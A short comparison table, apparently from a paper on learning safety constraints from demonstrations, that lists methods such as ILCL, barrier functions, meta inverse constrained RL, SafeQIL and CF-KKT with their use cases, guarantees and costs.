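| The rule concerns single states | ILCL | None for the genetic search | Similar or higher: the same loop plus a search over formulas |
| The user wants a new policy, not a filter | Barrier function from a learned constraint | The robot stays safe if the barrier function is exact | Lower per round, but needs equations of motion and a controller |
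| All tasks share one constraint | Meta inverse constrained reinforcement learning | A stationary point after order 1/ε² iterations, and a bound on the error for a new task | Probably no lower in training, but few demonstrations per new task |
| The nested loop is affordable | SafeQIL | A bound on values, for yes-or-no safety labels only | Lower: one training run per task, but no reusable rule |
| The learner may act unsafely in training | CF-KKT | Selected behaviour breaks the rule, if expert, model and value estimate are exact | Lower: no rounds and no simulator |
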